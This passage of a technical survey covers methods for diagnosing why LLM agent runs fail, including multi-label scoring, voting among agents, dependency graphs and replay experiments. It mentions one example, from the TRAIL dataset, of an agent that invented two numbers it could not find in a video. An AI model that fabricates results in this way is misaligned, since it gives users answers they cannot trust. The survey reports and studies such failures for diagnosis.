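- Exact match is 1 if Ŷ and Y are identical and 0 otherwise.
- Hamming distance is the number of missed labels plus the number of extra ones.
- Jaccard overlap is |Y ∩ Ŷ| / |Y ∪ Ŷ|, the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either.
- F1 is 2|Y ∩ Ŷ| / (|Y| + |Ŷ|). It combines precision, the share of the analyser's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it found.

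The table shows scores for six answers for the skipped-check run, where Y contains the price error and the skipped check. Higher scores are better for every measure except Hamming distance, where lower is better.

| Answer | Exact match | Hamming distance | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Price error only | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Both causes and one extra label | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
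| Price error and one wrong label | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| No labels | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All 12 labels | 0 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Hamming distance penalises a missed cause and a false one equally, but Jaccard and F1 penalise the missed cause more. Exact match gives no credit in either case. Hamming distance can also give a good score to an analyser that assigns no labels. An empty answer is right on 10 of the 12 pairs, or 83%, and this percentage rises as the list of possible labels gets longer.

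None of these measures reflects how the faults combined. Missing a label does more immediate harm in the wrong-date run, where both faults need repairing, than in the skipped-check run, where repairing either one is enough. The main harm from an extra label is the time spent investigating it.

*CTBench*, a benchmark in which agents diagnose telecom faults, distinguishes between omitting an independent cause and adding causes that a minimal explanation doesn't need. The same distinction would work for grading diagnoses of failed agent runs. In the wrong-total run, an answer that listed both the false fare and the total would include an unnecessary cause, since the total was wrong only because of the fare. Reporting the two errors separately would let a team decide which matters more to it.

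### Datasets with several labels per run

MAST is a list of 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems, such as disobeying the task specification, withholding information and verifying a result incorrectly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it with six expert annotators. A human or LLM annotator judges whether each mode is present in a run, so a run can receive any number of labels. The paper's final version includes more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Because the labels describe whole runs, they can show that an agent verified something incorrectly, but not which agent did so or at what step.

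TRAIL also records each error's location, usually a single model or tool call, along with its category and impact level. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as 148 traces with 841 annotated errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. In one run, an agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video and invented them instead. The annotators marked four problems: poor retrieval, wasteful use of tools, a badly formatted tool call and the invented answer.

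Madvil and colleagues detect such problems by judging each call separately and then the agent's behaviour as a whole. In the YouTube run, they found the invention both ways, the formatting error only by judging the calls separately, and the poor retrieval and the waste only by judging the behaviour as a whole.

The next table compares this method, which uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, with a single GPT-5.4 prompt that contains the whole trace. Location accuracy is the share of reported errors at a location that the annotators marked, and joint accuracy also requires the right category. The single-prompt scores exclude the 6.0% of GAIA traces and 22.6% of SWE-bench (software repair) traces that were too long for the model.

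| Method | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Separate and overall judgements | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The improvement is large, but both measures count only the errors the analyser reports. An analyser that reported one certain error per trace would score 100% on both and miss at least 693 of the 841 errors. The F1 for categories, which also counts missed labels, improved less, from 0.434 to 0.547 on GAIA and from 0.504 to 0.698 on SWE-bench.

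AEGIS-Bench, which Kong and colleagues published in 2025, gets its labels by injecting errors, as *Who&When Pro* does. (It is unrelated to the *Aegis* study that classifies runs by their first failed subtask.) If a run with two injected errors fails, the labels don't show whether both were necessary for the failure.

### A small classifier for agents and errors

AFANet was trained on AEGIS-Bench and has 65,000 trainable parameters, compared with billions in an LLM. It represents each message as a node in a graph and connects it to the messages immediately before and after it and to the same agent's other messages. A node's features include the meaning of its text and how much its vocabulary differs from the rest of the conversation. A graph neural network then updates each node using its neighbours. Finally, AFANet combines each agent's nodes and scores that agent for every error type.

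The table gives F1 on AEGIS-Bench as a percentage, calculated from all predictions together.

| Analyser | Faulty agent | Error type | Agent and error type together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.5 | 11.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 40.3 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned, published score | 76.5 | 27.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned again by Li and colleagues | 41.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
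| AFANet | 74.2 | 27.0 | 17.4 |

AFANet is accurate for its size and classifies the test set in about a second, while the fine-tuned 14B model takes six minutes. But the comparison with o3 and Gemini gives AFANet an advantage, because those models were not trained on this dataset and date from 2025. On Who&When, which AFANet was not trained on, it scored 37.9 for identifying the faulty agent, compared with 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

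Even the best analyser rarely identifies both the faulty agent and what it did wrong. Finding the agent alone is much easier, so a high agent score is little evidence that the diagnosis would help a developer. The graph's contribution is also unclear. When Li and colleagues removed all its connections, the score for agent-error pairs rose from 17.4 to 18.5 on AEGIS-Bench but fell from 6.9 to 3.5 on Who&When.

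### Shares of labels and shares of runs

Once a run can have several labels, a percentage needs a clear denominator. In *UniACE*, which reports shares of all labels, "reasoning deficit" accounts for 52.1% of the labels for Gemini 3 Flash. The share of its failed runs with that problem is larger if runs have more than one label on average:

share of failed runs = share of labels × average number of labels per failed run.

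If the failed runs averaged one label each, 52.1% of them would have a reasoning deficit, compared with 78.2% if they averaged 1.5. A report that gives label shares should therefore also give the average number of labels per run.

A label's share of all labels can change even when the number of runs with that problem does not. Suppose that 60 of 100 failed runs have a reasoning deficit and 20 reached the step limit. Reasoning deficit then makes up 75% of the 80 labels. If the classifier also starts to label context overflow and finds it in 40 runs, reasoning deficit falls to 50% of the 120 labels, although the same 60 runs still have it.

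A failure mode can look much rarer as a share of all labels than as a share of traces. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applies MAST to its own traces and lists incorrect verification at 9.1%, but it also reports incorrect verification in 66% of failed traces for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% for Kimi K2 and 94% for GPT-OSS-120B. The 9.1% is probably a share of all labels. It is very unlikely to be a share of those models' traces, because the rate was at least 14% even among the successful ones.

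### How instructions change the number of labels

The average number of labels also depends on the classifier's instructions for doubtful cases. *CocoaBench* instructs its classifier to err on the side of inclusion, while Jiang and colleagues told their model to be conservative about adding labels. If a category clearly applies to 40 of 100 runs and might apply to another 30, the first instruction could produce a count of 70 and the second a count of 40 from the same runs. A difference in failure rates between two such studies would mostly reflect their instructions.

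*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a prompt can change the number of components that agents blame. In its experiment, the twelve agents of a simulated trading firm voted on which of 15 components had caused a failure. Each agent could name any number of components, and exactly one was faulty in every run. When agents based on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, voted directly from the record, they named an average of 7.6 components. When they first wrote a report on their own behaviour and that of the other agents, the average fell to 0.5, and 55% of the votes named no component.

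The request for the final vote was the same in both cases, but the instructions for the report told agents that finding nothing was a valid answer and that they should not "invent observations to appear thorough". The shorter votes also raised the accuracy of the group's verdict from 37% to 67%.

### Letting the agents vote on several faults

POIROT is a procedure in which the agents that took part in a failed run investigate it themselves. It works as follows:

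1. An LLM lists the components where a fault could have begun, including hardware and people.
2. Each agent writes a report on its own behaviour, anything suspicious in the behaviour of others, and its suspects.
3. The agents read all the reports and question one another.
4. Each agent votes privately, marking every component that it believes originated a fault.
5. The program adds up the votes and returns the k components with the highest totals, where k is the true number of faults.

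The votes have different weights, but giving them all the same weight changed none of the verdicts.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues created a benchmark called BLAME to test the procedure on combined faults. One part simulates a clinic that plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy, using invented patients. The simulation has seven components: a doctor, a chief of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist, all played by LLMs, plus the robot, the patient, a parent and the communication channels.

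The researchers defined five faults. The doctor understates the patient's pain and recommends the wrong plan, the chief makes the therapy too intense, and the physiotherapist argues for too many sessions. The robot reports a false sensory deficit, and the parent presses for more sessions than the protocol allows. The fifteen scenarios cover each fault alone, nine pairs and one combination of all five. With ten trials per scenario, they tested each method on 50 runs with a single fault and 100 with a compound one.

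An answer counts as correct only if it names every faulty component and no others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four methods. The single judge is one LLM that reads the whole record. "Independent votes" means each agent writes a report without seeing the others', "shared reports" means the agents read all the reports before voting, and the full procedure adds the questioning.

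| Model and number of faults | Single judge | Independent votes | Shared reports | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one | 32 | 86 | 72 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, several | 10 | 52 | 51 | 29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one | 58 | 64 | 76 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, several | 19 | 38 | 29 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one | 30 | 58 | 56 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, several | 4 | 17 | 20 | 12 |

Every method does much worse when a run has several faults. With DeepSeek, the full procedure drops from 68% to 29% and the single judge from 32% to 10%. Part of this drop comes from exact-match scoring, which gives zero to an answer that identifies only one of two faults, the same as to an answer that identifies neither.

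Some combinations of faults are much harder to identify than the individual faults suggest. When the DeepSeek agents voted independently, they identified the chief in all ten trials where only the chief was at fault, and the physiotherapist in all ten where only the physiotherapist was. When both were at fault, they never got the answer right. Both faults push the therapy in the same direction, so the agents may have mistaken one for a consequence of the other. If so, they had a reason to leave it out, because their instructions were to report root causes.

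### Why independent votes did better

In the clinic, reading the other reports made little difference to DeepSeek's accuracy on compound faults. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the questioning, after which agents blamed more components that were not at fault.

Sharing reports reduced accuracy far more in the trading firm, where DeepSeek's fell from 85.3% to 36.3%. Most reports mentioned a conspicuous but harmless anomaly in the firm's data feed, which contained financial results dated later than the simulated day. An agent voting independently usually accused the component whose behaviour it considered most serious, which was often the faulty one. After reading that several other agents suspected the fundamentals analyst, which had used the feed, many DeepSeek agents added the analyst to their votes. Few dropped their original suspect, so most votes still included the faulty component.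 But the analyst now had at least as many votes, and the procedure returned the analyst.

Adding up votes removes mistakes only if different agents make different ones. The DeepSeek agents in the trading firm were unanimous in none of the runs when they voted independently, but in 55% after they read each other's reports. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe this effect as changing the question from which component caused the failure to "what is anomalous in the session".

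Independent votes beat the single judge with all three models in both parts of BLAME and on Who&When, although one of the differences on Who&When was small enough to be due to chance. On BLAME, independent votes used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the judge. In the trading firm, the full procedure used about 80 to 110 times as many tokens as the judge and was less accurate than independent votes.

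### Knowing the number of faults in advance

POIROT receives k, the number of parties to blame, from the answer key, which a real investigator would not have. Suppose the doctor gets 3 votes, the robot 2 and the parent 1. POIROT blames only the doctor if k is 1, and both the doctor and the robot if k is 2.

The single judge doesn't receive this number, so it must decide how many components originated the fault as well as which ones. The one example in its prompt shows a single fault. Each of the clinic's seven components can be faulty or not, which gives the judge 128 possible answers. POIROT has only 7 possible answers when it is told that there is one fault, and 21 when it is told that there are two. With those options, guessing would succeed 14% or 5% of the time, well above the 0.8% that the paper gives for chance.

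The number also helps by removing components that were wrongly blamed. In the trading firm, no DeepSeek agent named only the faulty component in more than 8% of runs under the full procedure, yet the group's verdict was right in 66.7%. Many votes named the faulty component along with others that were not at fault, and keeping only the component with the highest total removed the others.

Knowing k may also explain an odd result in the clinic. With independent votes, the DeepSeek agents identified the doctor in only three of ten trials when the doctor was the only faulty component, but they identified both the doctor and the robot in eight of ten when both were faulty. When k was two, the answer had two places, so the doctor needed only the second-highest total to be included.

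The comparison with the single judge therefore overstates how well POIROT would work in practice, though nobody knows by how much. The judge can find two faults without being told how many to look for. With GPT-OSS-120B, it correctly named both the robot and the parent in all ten trials of that scenario. The comparison between independent votes and shared reports is fairer, because both versions are told to look for the same number of faults.

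A practical version would need a rule for how many components to return, such as every component that at least half the agents name as faulty. That rule would often return nothing for GPT-OSS-20B, because more than half of its independent votes in the trading firm were empty. A fair test would give the number of faults to both POIROT and the judge, or to neither, and score missed and extra components separately.

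### Problems that did not cause the failure

Even a perfect set of labels only records which problems were present. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found incorrect verification even in successful traces, in 14% of them for Gemini 3 Flash, 43% for Kimi K2 and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. The higher rates in failed traces suggest that these mistakes matter, but they don't show how many failures better checking would prevent. An agent that submits a wrong answer has often failed to notice the error, whatever caused it.

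TRAIL also includes errors from successful runs, and its impact levels record how serious the annotators judged each error to be. In the YouTube run, correcting only the invented numbers would probably have left the agent with no answer, since it had not found the real ones. Correcting the badly formatted call might have changed nothing, or it might have given the agent the evidence it lacked. All four labels can therefore be correct and still not show which correction would have made the run succeed.

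## Tracing errors through a dependency graph

A dependency graph shows whether one error led to another, which a set of labels does not. Each step of the run is a node, and an edge (arrow) leads from a step to any later step that used its output. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to 1980s program analysis.

The order of the steps is a poor substitute for a dependency graph, because a step may not depend on the one before it. *GraphTracer* (2025) gives the example of a step that combines several sources, where a failure that began further upstream can become visible.

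### Walking back from the failure

An analyser starts at the step where the failure became visible and follows the edges backwards to every step whose output fed into it, directly or indirectly. It then goes through those steps in order and separates those that introduced an error from those that passed one on. EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, uses an LLM to mark where a deviation appears, spreads, changes or gets corrected.

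With the payment as the visible failure, the three travel-booking runs have these graphs:

- Wrong-total run: fare note → total → payment.
- Wrong-date run: fare note → total → payment, and customer's request → date → payment.
- Skipped-check run: fare note → total → proposed booking → checker's approval → payment.

In the wrong-total run, the walk leads from the payment through the total to the fare note. The airline's page had the right fare, so the fare note is the only source of the error. In the wrong-date run, the walk splits into two branches, each containing an error. No edge connects the fare to the date, so neither error produced the other. This run would still have failed if only one fault had been corrected, but walking the graph reveals both.

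The skipped-check run is harder to analyse. Its graph is a single line, like that of an error chain, but the false fare did not cause the checker to leave the airline's page unopened. To recognise this second fault, the analyser must also ask whether each step did its own job with what it received. The booking agent passes this test because it added its two numbers correctly, but the checker fails because it never opened the page.

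A graph's shape also doesn't show how faults combine. In the earlier example of a hundred failed runs, a web search and a document reader both feed the answer. The graph looks the same whether the question needed both sources or either one would have been enough.

### How AgentEval chooses a root cause

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, evaluate agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing, whose runs average four to six steps. Their procedure works as follows:

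1. A program turns the log into a graph and gives each step a type: planning, choosing a tool, setting its parameters, running it or combining results.
2. GPT-4o scores each step from 1 to 5 on criteria for its type. It compares a plan with the user's request, but judges later steps by the context they received.
3. A step fails if it scores below a threshold, which is 2.5 for parameters and 3.0 for everything else.
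4. If a failing step has no failing parent (a step whose output it used directly), the program marks it as a root cause.
5. If it has failing parents, the program attributes its failure to the parent with the lowest score.

AgentEval's root-cause accuracy was 72% on 150 expert-annotated runs, compared with 38% when the same judge scored the steps without a graph. Pairs of experts agreed with each other in 81% of cases. The graph's advantage grew from 22 percentage points in runs of up to three steps to 42 points in runs of six or more. AgentEval's accuracy fell to between 52% and 61% on outside benchmarks.

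Of the 28% of attributions that were wrong, 41% (about 11% of all attributions) involved independent upstream failures that converged on one step. A rule that returns only one parent fails in these cases, as the wrong-date run shows. Suppose the judge gives the total a 2 and the date a 1. AgentEval then attributes the failed payment to the date, or to the total if the scores are reversed. A developer who follows either attribution repairs only one of the two faults. A step with a low score did its job badly, but it did not necessarily have a large effect on the outcome.

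Guo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among upstream steps:

| Strategy | Root-cause accuracy | False attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Parent with the lowest score | 72% | 6% |
| Step with the lowest score anywhere upstream | 75% | 14% |
| Parents' scores weighted by confidence in each edge | 73% | 9% |

They kept the first strategy because engineers lost more time chasing distant false leads than the extra accuracy saved. All three strategies return a single source, so none can give a complete answer for the wrong-date run.

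AgentEval marks a failing step as a root cause on reaching it if the step has no failing parent, so it would already have marked both the fare note and the date. It loses one of them only when it links the payment to a single parent. Keeping a link to every failing parent might help, because the developer could then follow both branches.

Even with that change, AgentEval would not identify the skipped check as a root cause. If the proposed booking scores badly because it contains the false fare, AgentEval treats the checker's failure as a consequence of the booking's failure. AgentEval can also miss the root cause in a simple chain. The judge might pass the total because it is the correct sum of the numbers the booking agent received. The payment would then have no failing parent, and AgentEval would call the payment the root cause.

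To check the attributions, Guo and colleagues replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs and rescored the later steps. The results supported the attribution in 26 of them. This is evidence that the chosen step affected later ones, but not that correcting it would have made the task succeed. Correcting the fare in the wrong-date run would improve the steps that use it, but the customer would still get the wrong day.

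A repair made during a four-month trial is better evidence of AgentEval's practical value. AgentEval traced 23% of a customer-service agent's failures to a bug that cut off part of the retrieved policy text, and fixing the bug lowered the failure rate by 8 percentage points. If the rate before the fix was still the initial 31%, the failures traced to the bug made up about 7 of those 31 points, so most of the affected runs probably had no other fault that would have made them fail.

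### Two ways to build the edges

CHIEF, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, builds a three-level graph of a run. An LLM divides the run into subtasks and summarises what each agent saw, thought, did and produced. It then draws edges between consecutive subtasks, between agents within a subtask, and between steps that pass data to each other. For the first two kinds of edge, it also describes how an upstream mistake would show up downstream.

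Next, the LLM writes acceptance criteria for every subtask and checks them from the last subtask to the first. When a subtask fails its criteria, the LLM examines the agents and then their steps. It excludes any step whose error can be explained by an upstream mistake. This leaves a set of candidates, but the final prompt limits the answer to "the SINGLE most responsible reasoning mistake".

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses stricter conditions for an edge. An LLM first lists suspicious steps. It then draws an edge from step p to a later step q only if q would not have happened without p and p would plausibly have been enough to cause q.

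Taken literally, these conditions exclude cases with several causes. If a step went wrong only because two earlier faults coincided, neither fault was sufficient, and if either fault alone would have caused the error, neither was necessary. An LLM may apply the conditions loosely and draw the edges anyway, but the definition doesn't support them.

DCFA makes a first guess from the graph and then searches the steps around it. To assess step i, it corrects all steps up to and including i, leaves the rest unchanged, and has an LLM predict the final answer. If S(i) is the similarity between that prediction and the correct answer, the gain from step i is

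ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).

The search starts at the first guess and moves forwards to the neighbour with the largest positive gain, repeating this until no neighbour has a positive gain. It then does the same backwards from the first guess. Finally, an LLM picks one decisive error from the steps the search visited.

This search cannot find both faults in the wrong-date run. If it starts at the fare note, it can move forward to the total and the payment, but it never goes back along the other branch to the date. If it starts at the payment, it follows only the parent with the larger gain.

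The gains also depend on the order of the corrections. Let S be 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the skipped-check run, correcting the price is enough, so the price gets the whole gain and the skipped check gets none. In the wrong-date run, S stays at 0 until the corrections reach the date, so the date gets the whole gain even though the price also needed correcting.

DCFA's definition covers runs that no single correction can fix. It identifies the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. For the wrong-date run, this gives a developer one step to correct, but correcting it is only half of the repair. *GraphTracer* also aims to find one root cause, although it defines a set of them.

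### Gains over reading the flat log

The next table gives step accuracy on Who&When in per cent. The figures for CHIEF come from one model, and those for DCFA are averages over six models. DCFA's first stage includes the list of suspicious steps as well as the graph.

| Method and runs | One prompt with the flat log | First stage, with the graph | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, Magentic-One | 5.2 | 19.0 | 29.3 |
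| CHIEF, CaptainAgent | 13.5 | 24.6 | 52.0 |
| DCFA, Magentic-One | 3.7 | 17.2 | 20.7 |
| DCFA, CaptainAgent | 20.8 | 42.9 | 44.8 |

DCFA gets most of its improvement from the first stage. Its local search adds 2 to 3.5 points and raises the running time from about 32 seconds to 300. CHIEF depends more on what it does after building the graph. With the graph alone, its accuracy in naming the agent at fault in Magentic-One runs fell from 50.0% to 37.9%, perhaps because the extra structure overloaded the LLM.

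However, the flat-log scores are a weak baseline. Ma and colleagues raised them considerably just by numbering the steps in the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, without a graph, scored higher than CHIEF on Magentic-One runs.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, finds the exact step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs with the model GLM-5.2, compared with 17.9% for a single prompt containing the whole log. If answers may be one step off, the scores are 57.1% and 46.7%, and with three steps of tolerance they are 71.7% and 68.5%. Much of DeFA's advantage therefore comes from choosing the right step among neighbouring ones. DeFA, too, returns only one step when several qualify.

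### Wrong and missing edges

A log records what each agent did, but rarely which earlier information it relied on. Some edges are easy to establish, such as the one from a tool request to its result. Deng and colleagues have an LLM work out how the log marks these pairs, and a program then matches each request to its result. For other edges, the LLM has to infer from the text whether one step used another's content.

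Different models infer different graphs from the same runs. DCFA's graphs of Magentic-One runs averaged 46 edges with one small model and 69 with another. In one of these runs, a web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator carried on at step 9, and an assistant invented the missing details at step 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro's graph first led to step 9 and GPT-5's to step 12, which is the labelled answer. DCFA's local search then moved Gemini's answer to step 12.

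Even an edge taken directly from the log shows only possible influence, because an agent may read a database row and then ignore it. Zhao notes that such edges prove only shared access to a resource, and distinguishes them from edges that developers record through extra logging and edges that rest on an assumption. For one benchmark, Zhao had to connect each important database change to every earlier read, because the log did not show which read the agent had used.

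Zhao also tested whether the edges help predict which runs fail. In six collections of runs, the recovered graphs did not clearly outperform altered graphs in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. The test is narrow because it predicts failure from four summary numbers, two of which could not change in the altered graphs, and does not trace the cause. Still, it shows that a graph can seem informative even if its edges point to the wrong steps.

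A missing edge is more dangerous for attribution because it can hide a cause completely. If the graph of the wrong-date run had no edge from the date to the payment, the backward walk would find only the price. CHIEF's subtask edges connect only consecutive subtasks, so if the agents found a flight, then a hotel, and then booked, no subtask edge would link the fare to the booking. CHIEF's step edges could still record that link, and EMFA also connects non-consecutive subtasks. EMFA looks for repetitive loops separately because agents can repeat a failing action without passing any information along an ordinary edge.

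An error can influence an agent's later steps while leaving almost no trace in their text. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra studied agents that answer questions through a series of searches (*When Failures Propagate*, 2026). They put one fault into each run and let the agent continue, so their experiment does not cover several independent faults. In one run, they replaced "East Timor" in the results of the second search with "Chris Harrison". The agent never used the false name in a later query and finally answered that the information was missing. Only one of five diagnostic methods identified the second search as the source of the fault. The false text appeared in a later query in only 19 of the 301 cases that had an altered fact and at least one later query. An analyser that draws edges only where text reappears could miss such a fault.

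Omissions are even harder to trace, because a step that never happened has no output. In the wrong-date run, the operator had switched off the checker, so the graph has no node for it and a backward walk cannot reach it.

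## Testing causes by changing a step and rerunning the agent

A dependency graph shows which steps could have influenced a failure, but not whether correcting one of them would have prevented it. To test this by replay, the developer restores the run to its state just before a chosen step, changes the step, lets the agent continue, and checks whether it now succeeds. An LLM can respond differently each time, so the developer repeats the continuation several times and compares success rates.

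The comparison needs a control, because some continuations would succeed without the change. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replay the agent's original action from the same state for this purpose. With n continuations of each version,

effect of the change = successes after the new action / n − successes after the original action / n.

Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office. Each model saw the whole run and chose one step to change and a replacement action. The researchers then continued the run from that step five times with the original action and five times with the replacement. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models proposed replacement emails that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email, an effect of 80 percentage points.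 Another model changed the refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of the five that kept the original refund, an effect of −60 points.

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that rarely recovered when restarted before the first irreversible action, but luck still played a large part. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. The best analyser, Grok 4.7, had an average effect of 51.3 points after subtracting the control.

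### Redrawing, replacing and editing

Redrawing a step means having the same model decide again from the same state, which shows how much the failure depended on chance. If the research agent in the travel-booking example misread the airline's page every time, redrawing the fare note would never make the run succeed, even though the note is wrong.

Replacing the step with a corrected one comes closest to the but-for test. A person or another model must supply the correction, and if the run still fails, the correction may have been poor.

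A developer can also edit what the agent saw, such as a search result or an earlier message. For example, Pothuru and colleagues put a false name into search results. They resumed the agent after each change because an edited record alone can't show whether the agent would have noticed the fault and recovered.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that editing the agent's history doesn't change what has already happened in the world. Suppose the booking agent has already paid €620, and a developer then corrects the fare in its history from €240 to €420. The agent now sees a fare it would have rejected and a booking it would never have made. To measure the full effect of the wrong fare, the developer has to either restart the agent from before the error or correct both the history and the booking.

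### The point of commitment

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, finds the responsible step by redrawing. The method, CAR, can also force an action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. Its single-step estimator works as follows:

1. Keep every recorded action before step t.
2. Have the same model redo step t and everything after it, several times.
3. Calculate the share of these continuations that fail, F(t). For a run that originally failed, the effect of step t is 1 − F(t).
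4. Calculate a confidence interval for the effect, and repeat for every step.

Rerunning an agent from an early step also reruns every later step, so a harmless early step can appear to cause the failure. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order, decides whether to grant a refund, and writes a confirmation. It wrongly grants the refund 30% of the time. Rerunning the failed runs from the harmless lookup fixes 70% of them, because the agent also makes the refund decision again. Rerunning from the decision also fixes 70%, while rerunning from the confirmation fixes none.

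Shah therefore selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment. In the refund example, this method correctly selects the decision.

The rule works less well when two steps matter. Suppose that the research agent, the booking agent and the checker in the travel-booking example each independently repeat their own mistake in 30% of redraws. The table shows how often redrawing each faulty step would make the run succeed.

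| Run | Redraw the fare note | Redraw the later faulty step | Step the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, skipped check | 91% | 70% | Skipped check |
| Wrong price, wrong date | 49% | 0% | Wrong price |
| Wrong price, wrong total | 70% | 0% | Wrong price |

With enough reruns, Shah's rule will select the later fault in any conjunctive failure like the skipped-check run, whereas the earliest-decisive-error rule selects the earlier one. In the wrong-date run, Shah's rule selects the price and assigns no effect to the date, because the price is already wrong when the booking agent enters the date.

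The answer can also depend on the number of reruns. If the checker skipped the page in 90% of redraws, about two of 20 reruns would succeed. A simple 95% bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, excludes zero only if at least four of the 20 succeed. With 20 reruns, the rule would therefore usually pass over the checker and select the price.

In the skipped-check run, the two effects add up to 161%, so they can't be read as shares of responsibility. Shah offers a separate estimator based on Shapley values for dividing responsibility between interacting steps. Both estimators gave the expected results on small synthetic models with known causes, but Shah has not validated them on failures of real agents.

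Redrawing also helps little when an agent can't do the task at all. *Before the Fall* (2026) checks for this by comparing the probability of failure from a point in the recorded run with the probability from the start. If the agent fails 95% of the time from either point, nothing it did in between made failure much more likely.

### Scoring a step by its best correction

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test corrections instead of redraws. An LLM proposes K small corrections to each step, and the step's causal responsibility score is

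CRS(t) = 1 if at least one of the K corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

The main experiments use K = 3. Raising K can turn a score of 0 into 1 but never the reverse. If each proposal independently rescues the run with probability r, then

probability that the score is 1 = 1 − (1 − r)ᴷ.

If each proposed change independently has a 10% chance of success (r = 10%), the probability that at least one succeeds is 27% with three proposals, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. A high score may therefore reflect the number of proposals tried rather than the importance of the step.

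Luck has the same effect, because the score doesn't subtract the success rate of the original action. If a harmless step had the 27.7% success rate that Canale and Soulis measured for unchanged actions, three live continuations would give it a score of 1 about 62% of the time. Comparing average success rates with and without the correction would avoid this, and more reruns would then make the estimate more precise instead of pushing it up.

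CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate ranged from 21.9% on difficult web-search questions to 52.4% on school mathematics. The researchers executed the corrected runs only for programming tasks. On the other three benchmarks, an LLM predicted whether the correction would lead to success. The researchers manually checked 30 repairs on each of the two web benchmarks. Of the repairs that were clear enough to judge, they confirmed 90.9% on the web-search questions and 86.2% on medical questions. Adjusting for these errors lowers the repair rates from 21.9% to 19.9% and from 44.5% to 38.4%, respectively.

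The LLM also had the correct answer while proposing repairs, but was instructed not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on the web-search questions and from 64.7% to 58.7% on the medical ones. It rose slightly on mathematics and by 6.4 percentage points on programming. The web-search results therefore depend partly on information that a developer investigating a new failure may not have.

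Bonagiri and colleagues report that often only one to three steps in a failed run score 1, but in one of their own tests the average would be about six. With K = 5 on 100 failed mathematics runs, 615 of 825 steps had at least two successful proposals, so they would all score 1. The sample may be unusual, since 96 of the 100 runs had a successful repair, far above the 52.4% in the main experiment. Still, a score that flags three-quarters of the steps is little help in finding where the failure began.

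The reported precision of the scores is also hard to interpret. Bonagiri and colleagues define it as the share of steps scoring 1 for which at least one proposal rescues the run. By that definition it must be 100%, yet they report 68% to 84%. If these figures come from a second test of the same steps, then 16% to 32% of the steps that scored 1 had no proposal that rescued the run the second time.

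### Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

*Repair or Resample?* examines whether repair methods correct the recorded failure or merely give the agent another attempt. Its replay program, SymTrace, stores every request to a model or tool along with the response. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents and answers each request with the stored response. If a new request doesn't match the recorded one, the replay ends. At the chosen step, SymTrace can add a repair instruction, and from then on the models and tools respond live.

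In 536 failed runs, the original failure recurred in 67.97% of complete reruns and 80.78% of replays. In 71% of the cases, only two or three events came before the failure, so replay had little to hold fixed. The recurrence rate in those cases was about 10 percentage points higher with replay than with a complete rerun. The difference was 26 points when replay could preserve at least nine events.

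Successful runs were unstable too. When the researchers reran 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed, even at a sampling temperature of zero. A single rerun after a change is therefore weak evidence of whether the change worked.

The next table compares complete reruns with three ways of intervening during a replay.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
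| Complete rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervention at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

SymTrace, the last method, uses rules and an LLM judge to look for symptoms such as repeated actions or a violated constraint. It then returns to the suspicious step and adds an instruction suited to the symptom. This repaired far more runs than the random-step control, so an extra attempt can't explain most of its success. But the control had no information about the symptom, and a useful instruction might have helped at any step. The result shows that the whole intervention works better than chance, but it doesn't show that the chosen step caused the failure.

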